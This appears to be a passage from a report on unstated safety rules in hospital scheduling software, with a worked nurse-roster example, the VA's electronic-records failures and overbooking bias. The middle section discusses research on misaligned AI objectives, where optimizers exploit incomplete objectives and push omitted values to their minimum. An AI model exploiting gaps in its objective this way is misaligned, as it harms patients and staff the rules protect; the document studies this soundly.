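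Contracts are another cause. Hospitals often buy software from outside suppliers, and Gervasi and colleagues note that when a requirements document is the basis of the agreement, analysts have to gather requirements separately at the start. The head nurses at Yamanashi revealed implicit rules by criticizing generated rosters, but no roster exists at that stage. In the same book, Maalej and Thurimella cite estimates that requirements work rarely gets more than 2–4% of a project's effort, and that a defect costs about 200 times as much to fix in production as at the requirements stage. A ward manager who remembers a rule after the contract is signed is therefore asking for an expensive change. More time doesn't fully solve the problem, since Gymnaste's developers took five years and some constraints were still implicit.

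The analyst may also be talking to the wrong person. Ferrari and colleagues interviewed an engineer who wanted software to help buy components in line with a new regulation, and they learned only after some discussion that the engineer didn't know what the regulation required. In a hospital, the director of nursing might say that every night shift has an experienced nurse, because that's the policy, while the ward manager knows that on two nights a week that nurse is a temporary one who has never worked on the ward. Gervasi and colleagues warn that people who try to fill holes in someone else's knowledge will most probably produce something nonsensical or plain wrong.

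An expert who knows a rule may leave it out because the analyst asks the wrong question, a cause that Sutcliffe and colleagues list alongside deliberate withholding. An analyst who asks for "constraints" may get a list of contracted hours and legal rest periods, because that's what the word suggests. Developers also don't always ask. Sporsem and colleagues found that developers at DNV filled some gaps with their own logic, even though they had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and could contact them afterwards.

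### Impossible to state, or just not stated?

If Polanyi's remark applied to every unwritten scheduling rule, there would be little point in asking ward managers for them. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that the word "tacit" covers three things:

- Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realize what the listener needs to know.
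- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Science could in principle spell it out, even if the cyclist can't.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and sharing its standards. Collins sees no way of making it explicit, as far as anyone can foresee.

All three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to a person who lacks them. In his first study, Collins looked at scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. They needed contact with people who had already built one, although much of what they lacked was relational knowledge, which somebody could have told them.

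Most of the rules in this report's examples are relational. "Never staff a night only with newly qualified nurses" and "keep Ana and Ben apart on nights" are short sentences that a stranger can understand. Experts leave such rules out because they assume others know them, forget to mention them, or want to be discreet. They might state them if asked better questions or promised confidentiality.

This doesn't prove that every rule can be stated, because any list of examples contains only rules that somebody has managed to state. Applying a rule can also take judgment that its wording leaves out. The rule may not say how many months of experience are enough, or whether a nurse returning after five years away counts as new. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.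 Deciding how weak the staffing on a Saturday night can be before it's unsafe seems to be a similar judgment.

Some scholars reject the idea that such knowledge can't be put into words. Zappavigna (2007), in *Eliciting Tacit Knowledge with a Grammar-Targeted Interview Method*, argues that people do express what they know, through grammatical patterns they use without noticing, and that Polanyi's remark rests on a weak model of language. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence for his third category shows only that people learn from each other, not that any knowledge belongs to a group. Gervasi and colleagues treat the matter as one of effort. Someone could spend a year learning color science to specify an exact shade, but no project would wait that long, so in practice the shade can't be expressed.

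For hospital software, the effort of putting a rule into words is probably the most useful thing to consider. A builder needs to know whether anyone can express a ward manager's judgment well enough before the system goes live, not whether it could ever be expressed. A rough check is to write down the rule as the manager explains it, have someone from another ward apply it to new rosters, and compare the verdicts with the manager's. If they mostly agree, the manager has stated the rule. If the manager keeps rejecting rosters that the written rule allows, something is still missing, though the check can't show whether it's a second rule or a judgment that no rule captures.

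The remedy depends on why the rule was left out. If the manager could state the rule but hasn't, a cue may be enough, such as a draft roster that breaks it. If the manager can make a judgment but not explain it, more interviews won't help much. The builders can leave that decision with the manager or try to infer a pattern from the manager's past choices. If the manager never knew the rule, as with the one about ventilation, the builders have to get it from another person or a document.

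Secrets need a different approach. Collins finds them less interesting in theory than collective knowledge, while *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) focuses on them because they blur the line between tacit and explicit. The ward manager with the informal agreement about a drug error can already state the rule, so a better interview wouldn't solve the problem, but a form that doesn't ask for reasons might. Gymnaste's format for rules about who works together takes two names and a word such as "never", and has no place for an explanation. This would make it easier to enter a sensitive rule, but harder for anyone later to tell whether the rule protects patients or the manager's friends.

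## Why does an optimizer break a rule it was never given?

When a ward manager never mentions a rule, the software goes live without it. The optimizer can then break that rule far more often than chance would suggest, even when many of the schedules that satisfy the other rules also satisfy the missing one. A very small roster is enough to show why.

### Six nurses, three nights

An invented ward has three experienced nurses, Eve, Finn and Gita, and three newly qualified ones, Hal, Iris and Jo. Each nurse works one night, Saturday, Sunday or Monday, and each night needs two nurses. The ward manager also follows a rule that every night must have at least one experienced nurse, but nobody has told the optimizer's builders about it.

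There are 15 ways to choose two of the six nurses for Saturday and then 6 ways to choose two of the remaining four for Sunday. The last two work Monday, which makes 15 × 6 = 90 possible rosters. Three experienced nurses can cover three nights only if each takes a different night, which they can do in 6 ways. The new nurses can then fill the other places in 6 ways, so 6 × 6 = 36 rosters obey the rule. A program that picked a roster at random would pick a safe one 40% of the time.

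The experienced nurses would all rather work Monday, because they want the weekend with their families. The new nurses would all rather work Sunday, because it pays extra. The software's objective assigns one point for each experienced nurse on Monday and one for each new nurse on Sunday, and the software searches for the schedule with the highest total.

| Score | Number of rosters | Rosters that obey the rule |
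|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 |

A roster scores 4 by putting two experienced nurses on Monday and two new ones on Sunday, with one of each left for Saturday. All nine of these rosters break the rule. Every safe roster has one experienced nurse on Monday and one new nurse on Sunday, so it scores exactly 2. The chance of a safe result has dropped from 40% to zero, although the nurses only asked for shifts they liked and nobody asked for an unsafe Sunday.

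A weaker search would choose unsafe rosters less often. Suppose a program draws k rosters at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The result is safe if no draw scores above 2 and at least one scores 2. The probability of this is 0.7^k − 0.3^k, which is 40% for one draw, 17% for five and 3% for ten. So a hospital that bought a better solver to grant more requests would get fewer safe rosters.

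Suppose the manager mentions the rule, and the builders add it as a soft constraint with a penalty of p for each night without an experienced nurse. An unsafe roster always has exactly one such night, so the best unsafe roster now scores 4 − p, while the safe ones still score 2. If p is below 2, the software still puts two new nurses on Sunday. If p is exactly 2, the best safe and unsafe rosters tie. The software is sure to follow the rule only if p is above 2, because following it lowers the best score by 2 points.

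That threshold depends on everything else in the objective. If the hospital later makes each request worth 3 points, the best unsafe roster scores 12 before the penalty and the safe ones score 6. The penalty must then exceed 6, so the original 5 is no longer enough, even though the rule hasn't changed. Smet calls ordering constraints by priority a complex and unintuitive task for practitioners, and this is probably one reason. A hard constraint avoids the problem because no number of points can outweigh it, but the software then finds no roster at all in a week when a newly qualified nurse has to stand in for Gita.

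### What a missing constraint does to the best schedule

The same thing happens in much larger problems. Let F be the set of schedules that satisfy every stated rule, and let S be the set of schedules in F that also satisfy the unstated rule. Let best(F) and best(S) be the highest scores in F and S.

- best(F) ≥ best(S), because every schedule in S is also in F.
- The cost of the rule is c = best(F) − best(S).
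- If c is above 0, every top-scoring schedule in F breaks the rule. A schedule that kept the rule would be in S, and nothing in S scores more than best(S).

Mathematicians call the problem without the constraint a relaxation of the full problem. In the six-nurse example, F contains 90 rosters, S contains 36, and c is 2. The same argument applies to software that minimizes a penalty, with the signs reversed.

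A complete search returns the highest-scoring schedule, even if it is the only one that breaks the rule and a million others keep it. The proportion of unsafe schedules therefore doesn't affect the result, and neither does the size of c, as long as c is above zero.

Leaving out a rule also never lowers the best possible score, so a manager can't detect the omission by looking for a low one. On the invented ward, the faulty system scores 4, while a correct one would score 2. A manager who compared two products by how many requests they granted would choose the one without the safety rule.

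Many safety rules probably do require giving something up. People tend to make rules against things that would otherwise happen because somebody wants them or because they save money. Schäfer and colleagues note that, in bed assignment, matching roommates may conflict with the nurses' workload. A program that scored only the match between roommates might fill one ward with frail patients in their eighties.

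Leaving out a rule is harmless if the objective already favors what the rule requires. Suppose each new nurse on the invented ward has a different experienced nurse as a mentor, and the software gives a roster one point for each new nurse who works with their own mentor. Six rosters get the full 3 points, and all six have an experienced nurse every night.

Leaving out a rule is also harmless if another rule implies it. If every night needs somebody certified to give intravenous drugs, and only the experienced nurses have the certificate, then F and S are the same set, and the builders have enforced the manager's rule without having heard of it.

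An optimizer can break the rule even when following it wouldn't lower the best possible score, because some of the top-scoring schedules may still be unsafe. If the ward had no preferences, all 90 rosters would tie, and the result would depend on how the program searched. A program that filled the nights in order from a staff list sorted by seniority would break the rule by putting Eve and Finn on Saturday, Gita and Hal on Sunday, and Iris and Jo on Monday.

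A harmless omission can also become harmful later. Once Iris and Jo pass the course on intravenous drugs, the certificate no longer guarantees an experienced nurse. If the hospital adds the points for shift requests to the points for mentoring, the best safe and unsafe rosters tie at 5 points, and any increase in the weight on requests makes the unsafe ones score higher. The person who changes the weight may not know that the mentoring points were keeping the nights safe.

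### Optimizing only some of what matters

The relaxation argument establishes that the rule gets broken, but not how bad the result is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about this for AI systems in general. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and gives a machine an objective that covers only J of them, where J is less than L. They assume that:

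- The person's utility, U, is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor that it can't go below.
- The machine's objective is continuous, rises with each attribute it covers and ignores the others. The machine pushes it as high as it will go.

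If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase one that is in the objective, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state isn't necessarily bad.

Their main theorem says when full optimization will bring utility down to or below a given level u, however low. This happens if an ignored attribute has a low enough minimum and the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Compactness means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Compactness is also necessary for the general result. Without it, a machine could maximize some incomplete objective while utility kept returning to at least u.

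The proof uses much the same step as the roster argument. Among the states with utility at least u, compactness guarantees that one scores highest on the machine's objective. Lowering an attribute the objective omits and using the freed resources to raise one it includes gives a higher score. The machine can therefore beat the best score available at utility u or above, and any state that does so must have utility below u.

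A simplified example shows how utility can change as the software optimizes. Suppose a ward divides 16 hours of a senior nurse's time between x hours on days and y hours on nights, and the ward's utility is √x + √y. The software counts only x.

| Hours on days | Hours on nights | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first, because days were short of senior staff time, but it then moves too much of that time away from nights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they put only two of these in the objective. Utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose.

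A hospital ward meets some of the theorem's assumptions. Its attributes often compete, because an experienced nurse who works Monday isn't there on Sunday. An omitted rule is by definition missing from the objective. Some solvers find the best possible score, though others stop at a good one.

Other assumptions of the theorem fail on a ward. Nurses come in whole numbers, so a roster can't change by the tiny amounts that the proof relies on. The theorem also assumes that more is always better, but a third experienced nurse on a quiet night may add nothing, and the ward manager's rule requires only one. The number of experienced nurses on a shift can't fall below zero, and the software still enforces the stated rules on staffing and rest. The theorem's conclusion that utility can fall without limit therefore doesn't apply to a ward. In the example with the senior nurse's hours, utility stops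 falling at 4, but 4 could still represent a night when nobody on duty recognizes that a patient is going into shock.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports another criticism, that the theorem covers only objectives that ignore some attributes completely. An objective might instead account for every attribute, but crudely. For example, rostering software that used pay grade to measure experience would treat a nurse with ten years on another kind of ward as fully experienced on this one.

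One model in the same paper has a finite number of states, which makes it closer to a rostering problem. A person gives each state a value from 0 to 1, and the builders can check only that the machine's values differ from the person's in no more than a certain share of the states. If the person considers no state perfect, an objective that leads to the worst state can pass this check as soon as it tolerates a single error, which for the 90 rosters is a tolerance of about 1.1%. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with four settings. The machine values three of them correctly and gives the highest value to the one in which two trains crash.

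The margin is wider if the person considers many states perfect rather than only one. If the ward manager saw all 36 safe rosters as perfect and the unsafe ones as bad to different degrees, the check would have to allow 37 errors out of 90 (41%) before such an objective could pass. But this result concerns errors that could fall on any roster. Builders who omit a rule will tend to overvalue every roster that breaks it, which on the invented ward means 54 of the 90.

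*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more hopeful argument. Most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and people could typically fix the objective. The paper's theory is about far more capable systems. Under its conditions, random behavior is safe, the danger comes from competence, and limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

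The six-nurse roster fits this only partly. A more competent optimizer is more likely to produce an unsafe roster, but a random roster is already unsafe 60% of the time. Limiting the search doesn't help much either, because every score above 2 comes from breaking the rule. Cross and colleagues mention one way to limit optimization, a "quantilizer", which chooses from the top share of the options instead of always taking the best. If the software chose at random from the top 30% of the 90 rosters, every choice would be unsafe. If it chose from the top 70%, 57% of the 63 rosters would be safe. Stopping early works well in the example with the senior nurse's hours, because the software can make real improvements before it does harm. Whether it would work on a particular ward depends on how much the software can gain without breaking the missing rule, and the builders can't work that out if they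 don't know the rule.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to their model remove the problem. If the machine has to keep every ignored attribute at its starting value, and its objective otherwise matches what the person wants, any rise in its score is a real improvement. A hospital that starts from a safe handmade roster would therefore have to restrict changes to the ignored attribute itself, because even a small change to the roster can make it unsafe. On the invented ward, swapping the experienced nurse on Sunday with the new nurse on Monday raises the score from 2 to 4 but leaves two new nurses alone on Sunday. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this restriction is hard to impose when the ignored attributes are numerous and unknown.

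In another version of the model, the person regularly gives the machine a new objective, made up of whatever they care about most then. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, the machine wastes no resources, and it moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. A head nurse who edits a roster and runs the solver again does something similar. The main difficulty there is noticing what's wrong with the roster, rather than keeping up, because wards make rosters weeks ahead.

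### What happens at the end of the month

Rostering software often makes one month's roster at a time. Suppose the limit is four nights in a row, and a nurse works the last three nights of March and the first three of April. Each roster is within the limit, but the nurse works six nights in a row. The software can prevent this only if it has the end of March's roster when it makes April's.

Smet writes that this is obvious to practitioners, and that academic research on rostering had largely ignored it. By the definitions of the four faults, the limit itself is misbuilt, because somebody did state it. The tacit part is that the count continues from one month to the next, which a ward manager would hardly think to mention. Leaving out March's shifts has the same effect as leaving out a rule, because the software then accepts April rosters it would otherwise reject.

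To measure the effect, Smet took ten problems from an international nurse-rostering competition and made five-month rosters for each in three ways. The first method solved all five months at once, which gives the lowest possible penalty. The second solved each month separately. The third also solved one month at a time, but took account of the month before. Smet then joined the months and added up the penalties for breaking rules about sequences of shifts, such as limits on how many days in a row a nurse works.

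| Method | Average penalty | Above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| All five months at once | 274 | |
| One month at a time, using the previous month | 283 | 3.0% |
| Each month separately | 308 | 12.5% |

Hospitals can't normally plan five months at once, because much of the information arrives too late and the problem gets too large, but using the previous month removes most of the avoidable penalty. These penalties cover many kinds of broken rule, some of which matter more for comfort than safety, so the 12.5% doesn't measure how many nurses would be dangerously tired.

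Overtime also carries over from month to month. On a ward that is always short of staff, somebody has to work more days than their contract allows, and a ward manager would normally try to give the extra days to somebody else the next month. Software that solves each month separately has no record of who worked them. Smet simulated a year of this kind of scheduling on ten problems. In one, a full-time nurse worked 48 more days than another with the same kind of contract.

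Smet's remedy adjusts each nurse's limits on working days based on how many days they worked the previous month. Suppose three nurses with the same contract worked 20, 18 and 17 days. The nurse who worked 20 owes nothing, and the others owe 2 and 3 days. If the contract sets a range of 10 to 16 days a month, the first nurse's range stays the same the next month, and the other two nurses' ranges become 12 to 18 and 13 to 19. This adjustment cut the 48-day gap to 8 days. Across the ten problems, the average gap between full-time nurses fell from 41 days to 9. But in one problem, the gap between nurses on 75% contracts rose from zero to 29 days.

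Builders can handle the end of the month easily enough once they think of it, as the Yamanashi team did.

### Who waits when a clinic overbooks

Some clinics give two patients the same appointment time because they expect some patients not to come. In predictive overbooking, software estimates each patient's chance of turning up. It then looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

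Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this method using data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed appointments more often than its other patients. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling made the Black patients in the data wait about 30% longer, although the objective had no term for race.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots, so two patients have to share a slot. If both come, one waits half an hour, and the delay also affects whoever has the next slot. The schedule with the least expected waiting puts the two patients least likely to come in the shared slot. To use invented numbers, two patients who each have a 90% chance of coming will both turn up 81% of the time, but two with a 60% chance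 will both turn up only 36% of the time.

In the example, patients d and e share a slot and patient c has the one after it. Patient a never waits, and patient b waits only if c, d and e all come. Patients c, d and e are Black. Shanklin and colleagues connect the difference in attendance to poverty, which is more common among Black Americans. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, the patients who do come wait longer because of them.

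The missing rule is that no racial group should regularly wait longer than another. Samorani and colleagues tried several ways of adding it, and Shanklin and colleagues compare the results:

| Change to the method | Racial gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | |
| Assume the same chance of coming for every patient | None | 14% |
| Predict attendance without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
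| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

The change that worked best keeps the same predictions but replaces one term in the objective. Instead of minimizing the waiting time of all patients, the software minimizes the waiting time of whichever racial group it expects to wait longer. It can no longer improve the score by moving delays from one group to the other, because whichever group then waits longer determines that term.

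Removing the gap this way lowers schedule quality by only 1%. The Black Women's Health Imperative, whose president co-wrote the study, announced the result by saying that machine learning in scheduling causes the disparity "but doesn't have to" (BWHI, 2019). A booking clerk choosing between two schedules that differed by 1% would probably let some other consideration decide. An optimizer always picks the higher-scoring schedule, even if one group waits 30% longer.

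This is only loosely a case of a tacit safety constraint. The study doesn't show that booking clerks kept waiting times equal before the software arrived. A longer wait isn't an injury either, although Shanklin and colleagues warn that in extreme cases some patients might not see a doctor at all, and that bad experiences can discourage people from seeking care. The 30% also appears to come from schedules the researchers computed from the clinic's data, not from measured waits. But the study uses real patients' records, so it is stronger evidence than an invented roster would be that a missing rule can do a lot of harm for very little gain.

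Removing socio-economic data from the predictions left a third of the gap in place, because a patient's history of missed appointments also correlates with race. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, an interview published by Virginia Commonwealth University, Harris says that explicitly addressing the bias worked best. He suggests that clinics check for gaps by sex or any other patient characteristic and correct them in the same way. But someone still has to think of each characteristic, and a clinic that balanced waiting times by race might keep giving the worst slots to patients who depend on an unreliable bus.

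Another option, used in *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024), is to cap each customer's worst-case wait instead of minimizing a weighted sum. Nobody has to identify a disadvantaged group in advance, but one group could still regularly wait almost to the limit while another is seen immediately. Either approach would improve on common research practice. *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) reports that appointment scheduling models still rarely consider fairness.

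## What do investigations and disputes over deployed systems show?

Invented rosters can show how an optimizer comes to break a rule that nobody gave it, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Finding that out requires examining systems in use and determining whether, in each failure, the rule was omitted, built incorrectly, given too little weight or overruled. The most detailed accounts come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans and whose inspector general's office investigates failures and publishes its findings.

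Schedulers at the VA choose appointment slots themselves. The software keeps lists, passes on orders and prompts staff, but it doesn't weigh goals against each other, so nobody can give a rule too little weight. These cases therefore reveal little about optimizers, but they show how safety rules get lost when a hospital changes its software. The builders of an optimizer could easily leave out the same rules.

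### A missed appointment in Columbus

In 2018 VA signed a $10 billion contract with Cerner, which Oracle later bought, to replace its patient records system. VA's clinics in Columbus, Ohio, began using the new scheduling software in August 2020 and the rest of the system in spring 2022. That spring, a patient with a history of depression, suicide attempts and inhalant use came back for treatment after a gap of more than ten months. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes what happened next, counting days from the patient's return.

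| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A nurse orders an appointment with a psychologist. By phone, the patient tells a nurse practitioner that they want to discuss restarting medication. |
| 3 | The patient sees the psychologist, who plans another visit in two weeks. |
| 14 | The patient misses that visit. The psychologist and an assistant each leave a voicemail, and the assistant mails a letter. |
| 16 | The patient misses a primary care appointment. |
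| 45 | An assistant phones and mails a letter about rebooking. |
| 56 | The patient dies of an accidental inhalant overdose. |
| 64 | An administrator reports that missed and canceled appointments aren't reaching the rebooking queue. |
| 121 | Local leaders receive a list of affected patients. |
| 135 | Oracle staff record the fault as resolved. |
| 136 | VA staff record the death, after hearing of it from a funeral home. |
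| 158 | Local leaders tell the family about the scheduling error and apologize. |

Since 2019, VA had required four attempts to reach a patient who missed a mental health appointment, three by phone on separate days and one by letter. When a scheduler marked an appointment as a "no show", the new software was supposed to put the patient in a queue that prompted staff to rebook. The assistant marked the appointment correctly on day 14, but the patient never appeared in the queue, so schedulers got no prompt. Nobody made the calls required on other days.

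The inspectors concluded that this lack of contact may have contributed to the patient's withdrawal from treatment and, ultimately, to the relapse and death. Their caution was justified because they also found several other failings. The nurse practitioner didn't take a full history or ask why the patient wanted medication again. The psychologist, who was unlicensed and worked under supervision, didn't thoroughly evaluate the patient's severe depression, and the supervisor missed this. A year earlier, VA had removed a warning about suicide risk from the patient's record. It should then have sent the patient caring notes at least monthly for a year, but a coordinator never passed on the name. The extra calls might not have worked, since staff had spent weeks in 2021 trying to reach the same patient by phone and mail.

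This is fairly easy to classify as a software fault. The rule had been in writing for three years, and the software had a queue meant to help staff follow it, but the rule was implemented incorrectly. An interview with an experienced scheduler wouldn't have prevented the fault, but a tester might have found it by marking a made-up appointment as missed and then checking the queue. The case shows that a harmful scheduling failure isn't always a sign of tacit knowledge.

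VA later committed a different fault when managers who knew the rule set it aside to suit the software. In May 2022 a national VA office issued a procedure for sites with the new software that required only two contact attempts, unless staff saw a clinical need for more. The director responsible told the inspectors that the software didn't readily track attempts for a particular appointment, and that the office had reduced the number to "make this workable". The director's team hadn't discussed the change with VA's mental health office. VA had also told staff that the new system's workflows took precedence over any conflicting policy.

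Tacit knowledge may still have played a part, because the written rule gave a number of calls without recording its purpose. An official in the mental health office told the inspectors that three calls had been an arbitrary choice, meant to show that VA was making a real effort to engage the patient. The official would have preferred at least two attempts and a letter. A manager with only the number can't tell which part of a rule is safe to cut, and in this case nobody asked the people who might have known.

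### Orders that nobody received

The VA medical center in Spokane, Washington, was the first to use the whole system, starting on October 24, 2020. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) describes how orders went missing there. Doctors ordering a follow-up visit or a scan had to choose a location from a drop-down list, and some of the locations didn't match the type of order. If a doctor picked one of those, the software accepted the order without indicating a problem and sent it to the "unknown queue", a list that the hospital's staff couldn't see.

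Patients were the first to notice the problem, when some asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported a lost order, and the next day Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 the total was over 11,000, made up of 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others. VA clinicians completed 1,286 case assessments and identified 149 adverse events, of which they rated two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor.

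One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran with a recent positive screen for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, so nobody booked the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a suicide plan and then spent time in a psychiatric unit. In a minor case, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment to manage it. VA defines minor harm as an event with no injury and no extra care, so most of the 149 patients probably experienced delay rather than injury.

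Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, disputed the larger number, arguing that the radiology orders came from walk-in patients and weren't really unfilled. Excluding them would leave 2,512. The inspectors kept the higher count because radiology staff had to deal with each order. Remy's explanation can't account for all the radiology orders, since the technician reported the problem after patients had asked about scans that nobody had booked. The dispute doesn't affect the count of 149 adverse events, which came from reviews of individual cases.

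The inspectors found no relevant policy or standard on how the new system should process orders, and so none requiring it to alert somebody when it couldn't deliver one. They relied instead on the general principle that safe care depends on orders arriving reliably and on time. VA's old system had enforced the rule by alerting the doctor to an invalid order and not letting the doctor sign it. Doctors who had worked with that system had no reason to think about undeliverable orders, so if asked what the new one must do, they would probably not have mentioned an alert.

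The inspectors also accepted that the queue "functions as intended". Its purpose was to catch orders that the software couldn't deliver, so that staff could correct them. The missing alert therefore wasn't a programming error. The drop-down list, however, was misbuilt, because it offered locations that couldn't receive the order and Cerner was responsible for matching the two. This produced undeliverable orders, which went unnoticed because there was no alert.

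The missing alert is the strongest candidate for an omitted rule in any of the VA investigations, but the evidence is incomplete, because a requirement can appear in a contract or design document even if no policy mentions it. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop that year as proof that Cerner and VA had discussed the queue. Cerner's documents named a VA leader as having approved it, but that leader and the leader's supervisor told the inspectors they hadn't known about the queue before the launch. If somebody at VA approved a queue without an alert and understood what that meant, the rule was overruled rather than omitted.

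A second unstated rule in Spokane was that somebody had to check the queue every day. Cerner's staff knew this. One of its leaders told the inspectors that all its clients have the queue and "monitor and work through" it, and customers had been discussing problems with it on a help forum since at least 2014. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner gave VA usable information about the queue before the launch. The builders held the knowledge and the hospital lacked it, so this isn't a tacit safety constraint in the usual sense. Interviews with Spokane's doctors couldn't have revealed the rule. Somebody would have had to ask Cerner what its other customers do every day to keep the system safe.

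The repairs took a long time. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022, and from March 2022 VA could list the queue's contents itself. On June 23, 2022, a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 that morning. The two figures may measure different things, because Remy's written reply gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, while the inspectors counted orders from six medical centers.

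Hospital leaders in the region didn't want VA to remove the queue. According to Remy, they found that it made care safer once they knew how to use it. This supports the view that the danger came more from the lack of rules about who should be told about undeliverable orders and who should check for them than from the queue itself.

### What VA knew before the launch

Schedulers had little say in the design. The VA Office of Inspector General's *New Patient Scheduling System Needs Improvement as VA Expands Its Implementation* (2021) examines VA's preparations for the launches in Columbus and Spokane. Cerner hosted national workshops where 18 councils of experts settled how the system would work, and only one scheduling supervisor attended. Columbus staff who tried the system just before the launch said they couldn't fully test it for their own clinics, and some schedulers discovered only after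 the launch that their clinics weren't in the system. The inspectors surveyed 213 schedulers who had used the new software. Of these, 97 had given feedback before the launch, and nine knew of a change that resulted.

This process is likely to miss many unwritten rules, but officials knew in advance about several of the gaps that the inspectors describe. For example, the old system could mail reminder letters automatically, and the new one couldn't. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Scheduling Challenges Within the New Electronic Health Record May Affect Future Sites* (2024) points out that no VA policy requires these letters. Yet some veterans relied on them, and a VA specialist said they reduce missed appointments. An analyst who worked only from VA's policies would have left them out, but the need for them wasn't tacit here, because the office in charge of the new system knew about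 the gap before the Columbus launch and went ahead anyway.

The same happened to a written rule in VA's scheduling directive, which requires supervisors to audit schedulers' work. VA had introduced twice-yearly audits after earlier inspections found problems. The audit tool didn't work with the new software, and officials overruled the directive by telling both sites that supervisors could stop the audits.

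The software also measured some waiting times incorrectly. Suppose a doctor orders a specialist visit on January 25, and on February 9 a scheduler books it for February 14. The patient has waited 20 days. If the patient prefers a video visit and the scheduler creates that appointment by hand, the software counts from February 9 and shows a wait of five days. VA's policy already defined when a wait begins, so the software implemented an existing rule incorrectly. This error could do more damage in an optimizer than in a booking system. An optimizer that minimized recorded waits and could change the type of appointment could reduce them by switching patients to video, even if the patients were seen no sooner.

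The automated reminder calls are a better candidate for an omitted constraint. The software sometimes told patients with telehealth appointments to check in at the front desk, and some of them traveled to the clinic during the COVID-19 pandemic for a visit they couldn't have there. No booking clerk would give that instruction, and hardly any would think to list "don't send phone patients to the front desk" as a requirement. It is equally possible that someone asked for separate wording and a programmer attached the wrong message, in which case the requirement was built incorrectly rather than omitted. Both sites turned off the calls for telehealth patients to stop the confusion. The software couldn't mail letters automatically either, so those patients then got no automatic reminder.

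The old system let clinicians read schedulers' notes, such as the reason for a canceled appointment. The new one keeps those notes in a program that clinicians can't open. This could matter for safety, since a psychiatrist might respond differently to a patient who canceled because of a new job than to one who said there was no point in coming. The VA Office of Inspector General found staff at five sites using three workarounds: clinicians asked schedulers, schedulers sent messages, or schedulers typed everything twice. VA's program office had decided that clinicians didn't need access to the program, so this isn't a clear case of omission, although nobody may have told the office what clinicians used the notes for.

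### What 1,712 trouble tickets recorded

For the same review, the inspectors also searched the support tickets that staff had sent to the supplier. A first keyword search produced 30,430 tickets, and a narrower one left 1,712 that might concern scheduling. Of these, 28 described a fault that earlier investigations hadn't identified. When a doctor takes a day off, a scheduler blocks the day, and the software is supposed to move that day's appointments to a queue for rebooking. Some appointments never reached the queue, and others disappeared from it. Staff at four of the five sites reported this between July 2021 and August 2023.

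This was another misbuilt rule, because the software had a queue for these appointments but it didn't work reliably. The number of tickets is a very poor measure of the harm. One ticket mentioned that the site had previously lost almost 200 appointments for a single clinician, and VA had no data on how many patients the fault affected. Some patients turned up for appointments that the schedulers didn't know they had to rebook.

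VA's program office told the inspectors that nothing would fall into this queue if schedulers followed "the right business rules", which meant rebooking patients before blocking the doctor's time. Some schedulers said they had never received them. As in Spokane, the people behind the system assumed users would follow a practice that they hadn't passed on to everyone who needed it. The inspectors added that a safety net should work even when someone forgets the first step.

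At some sites, schedulers began taking screenshots of a doctor's appointments before blocking the day, in case the software lost them. This habit has become an unwritten safety rule, which shows that replacing a system can create new tacit rules as well as lose old ones. If VA automates the task, a builder who studies the official procedure won't learn about the screenshots, and schedulers may not think to mention them because they see the practice as a way of coping with bad software.

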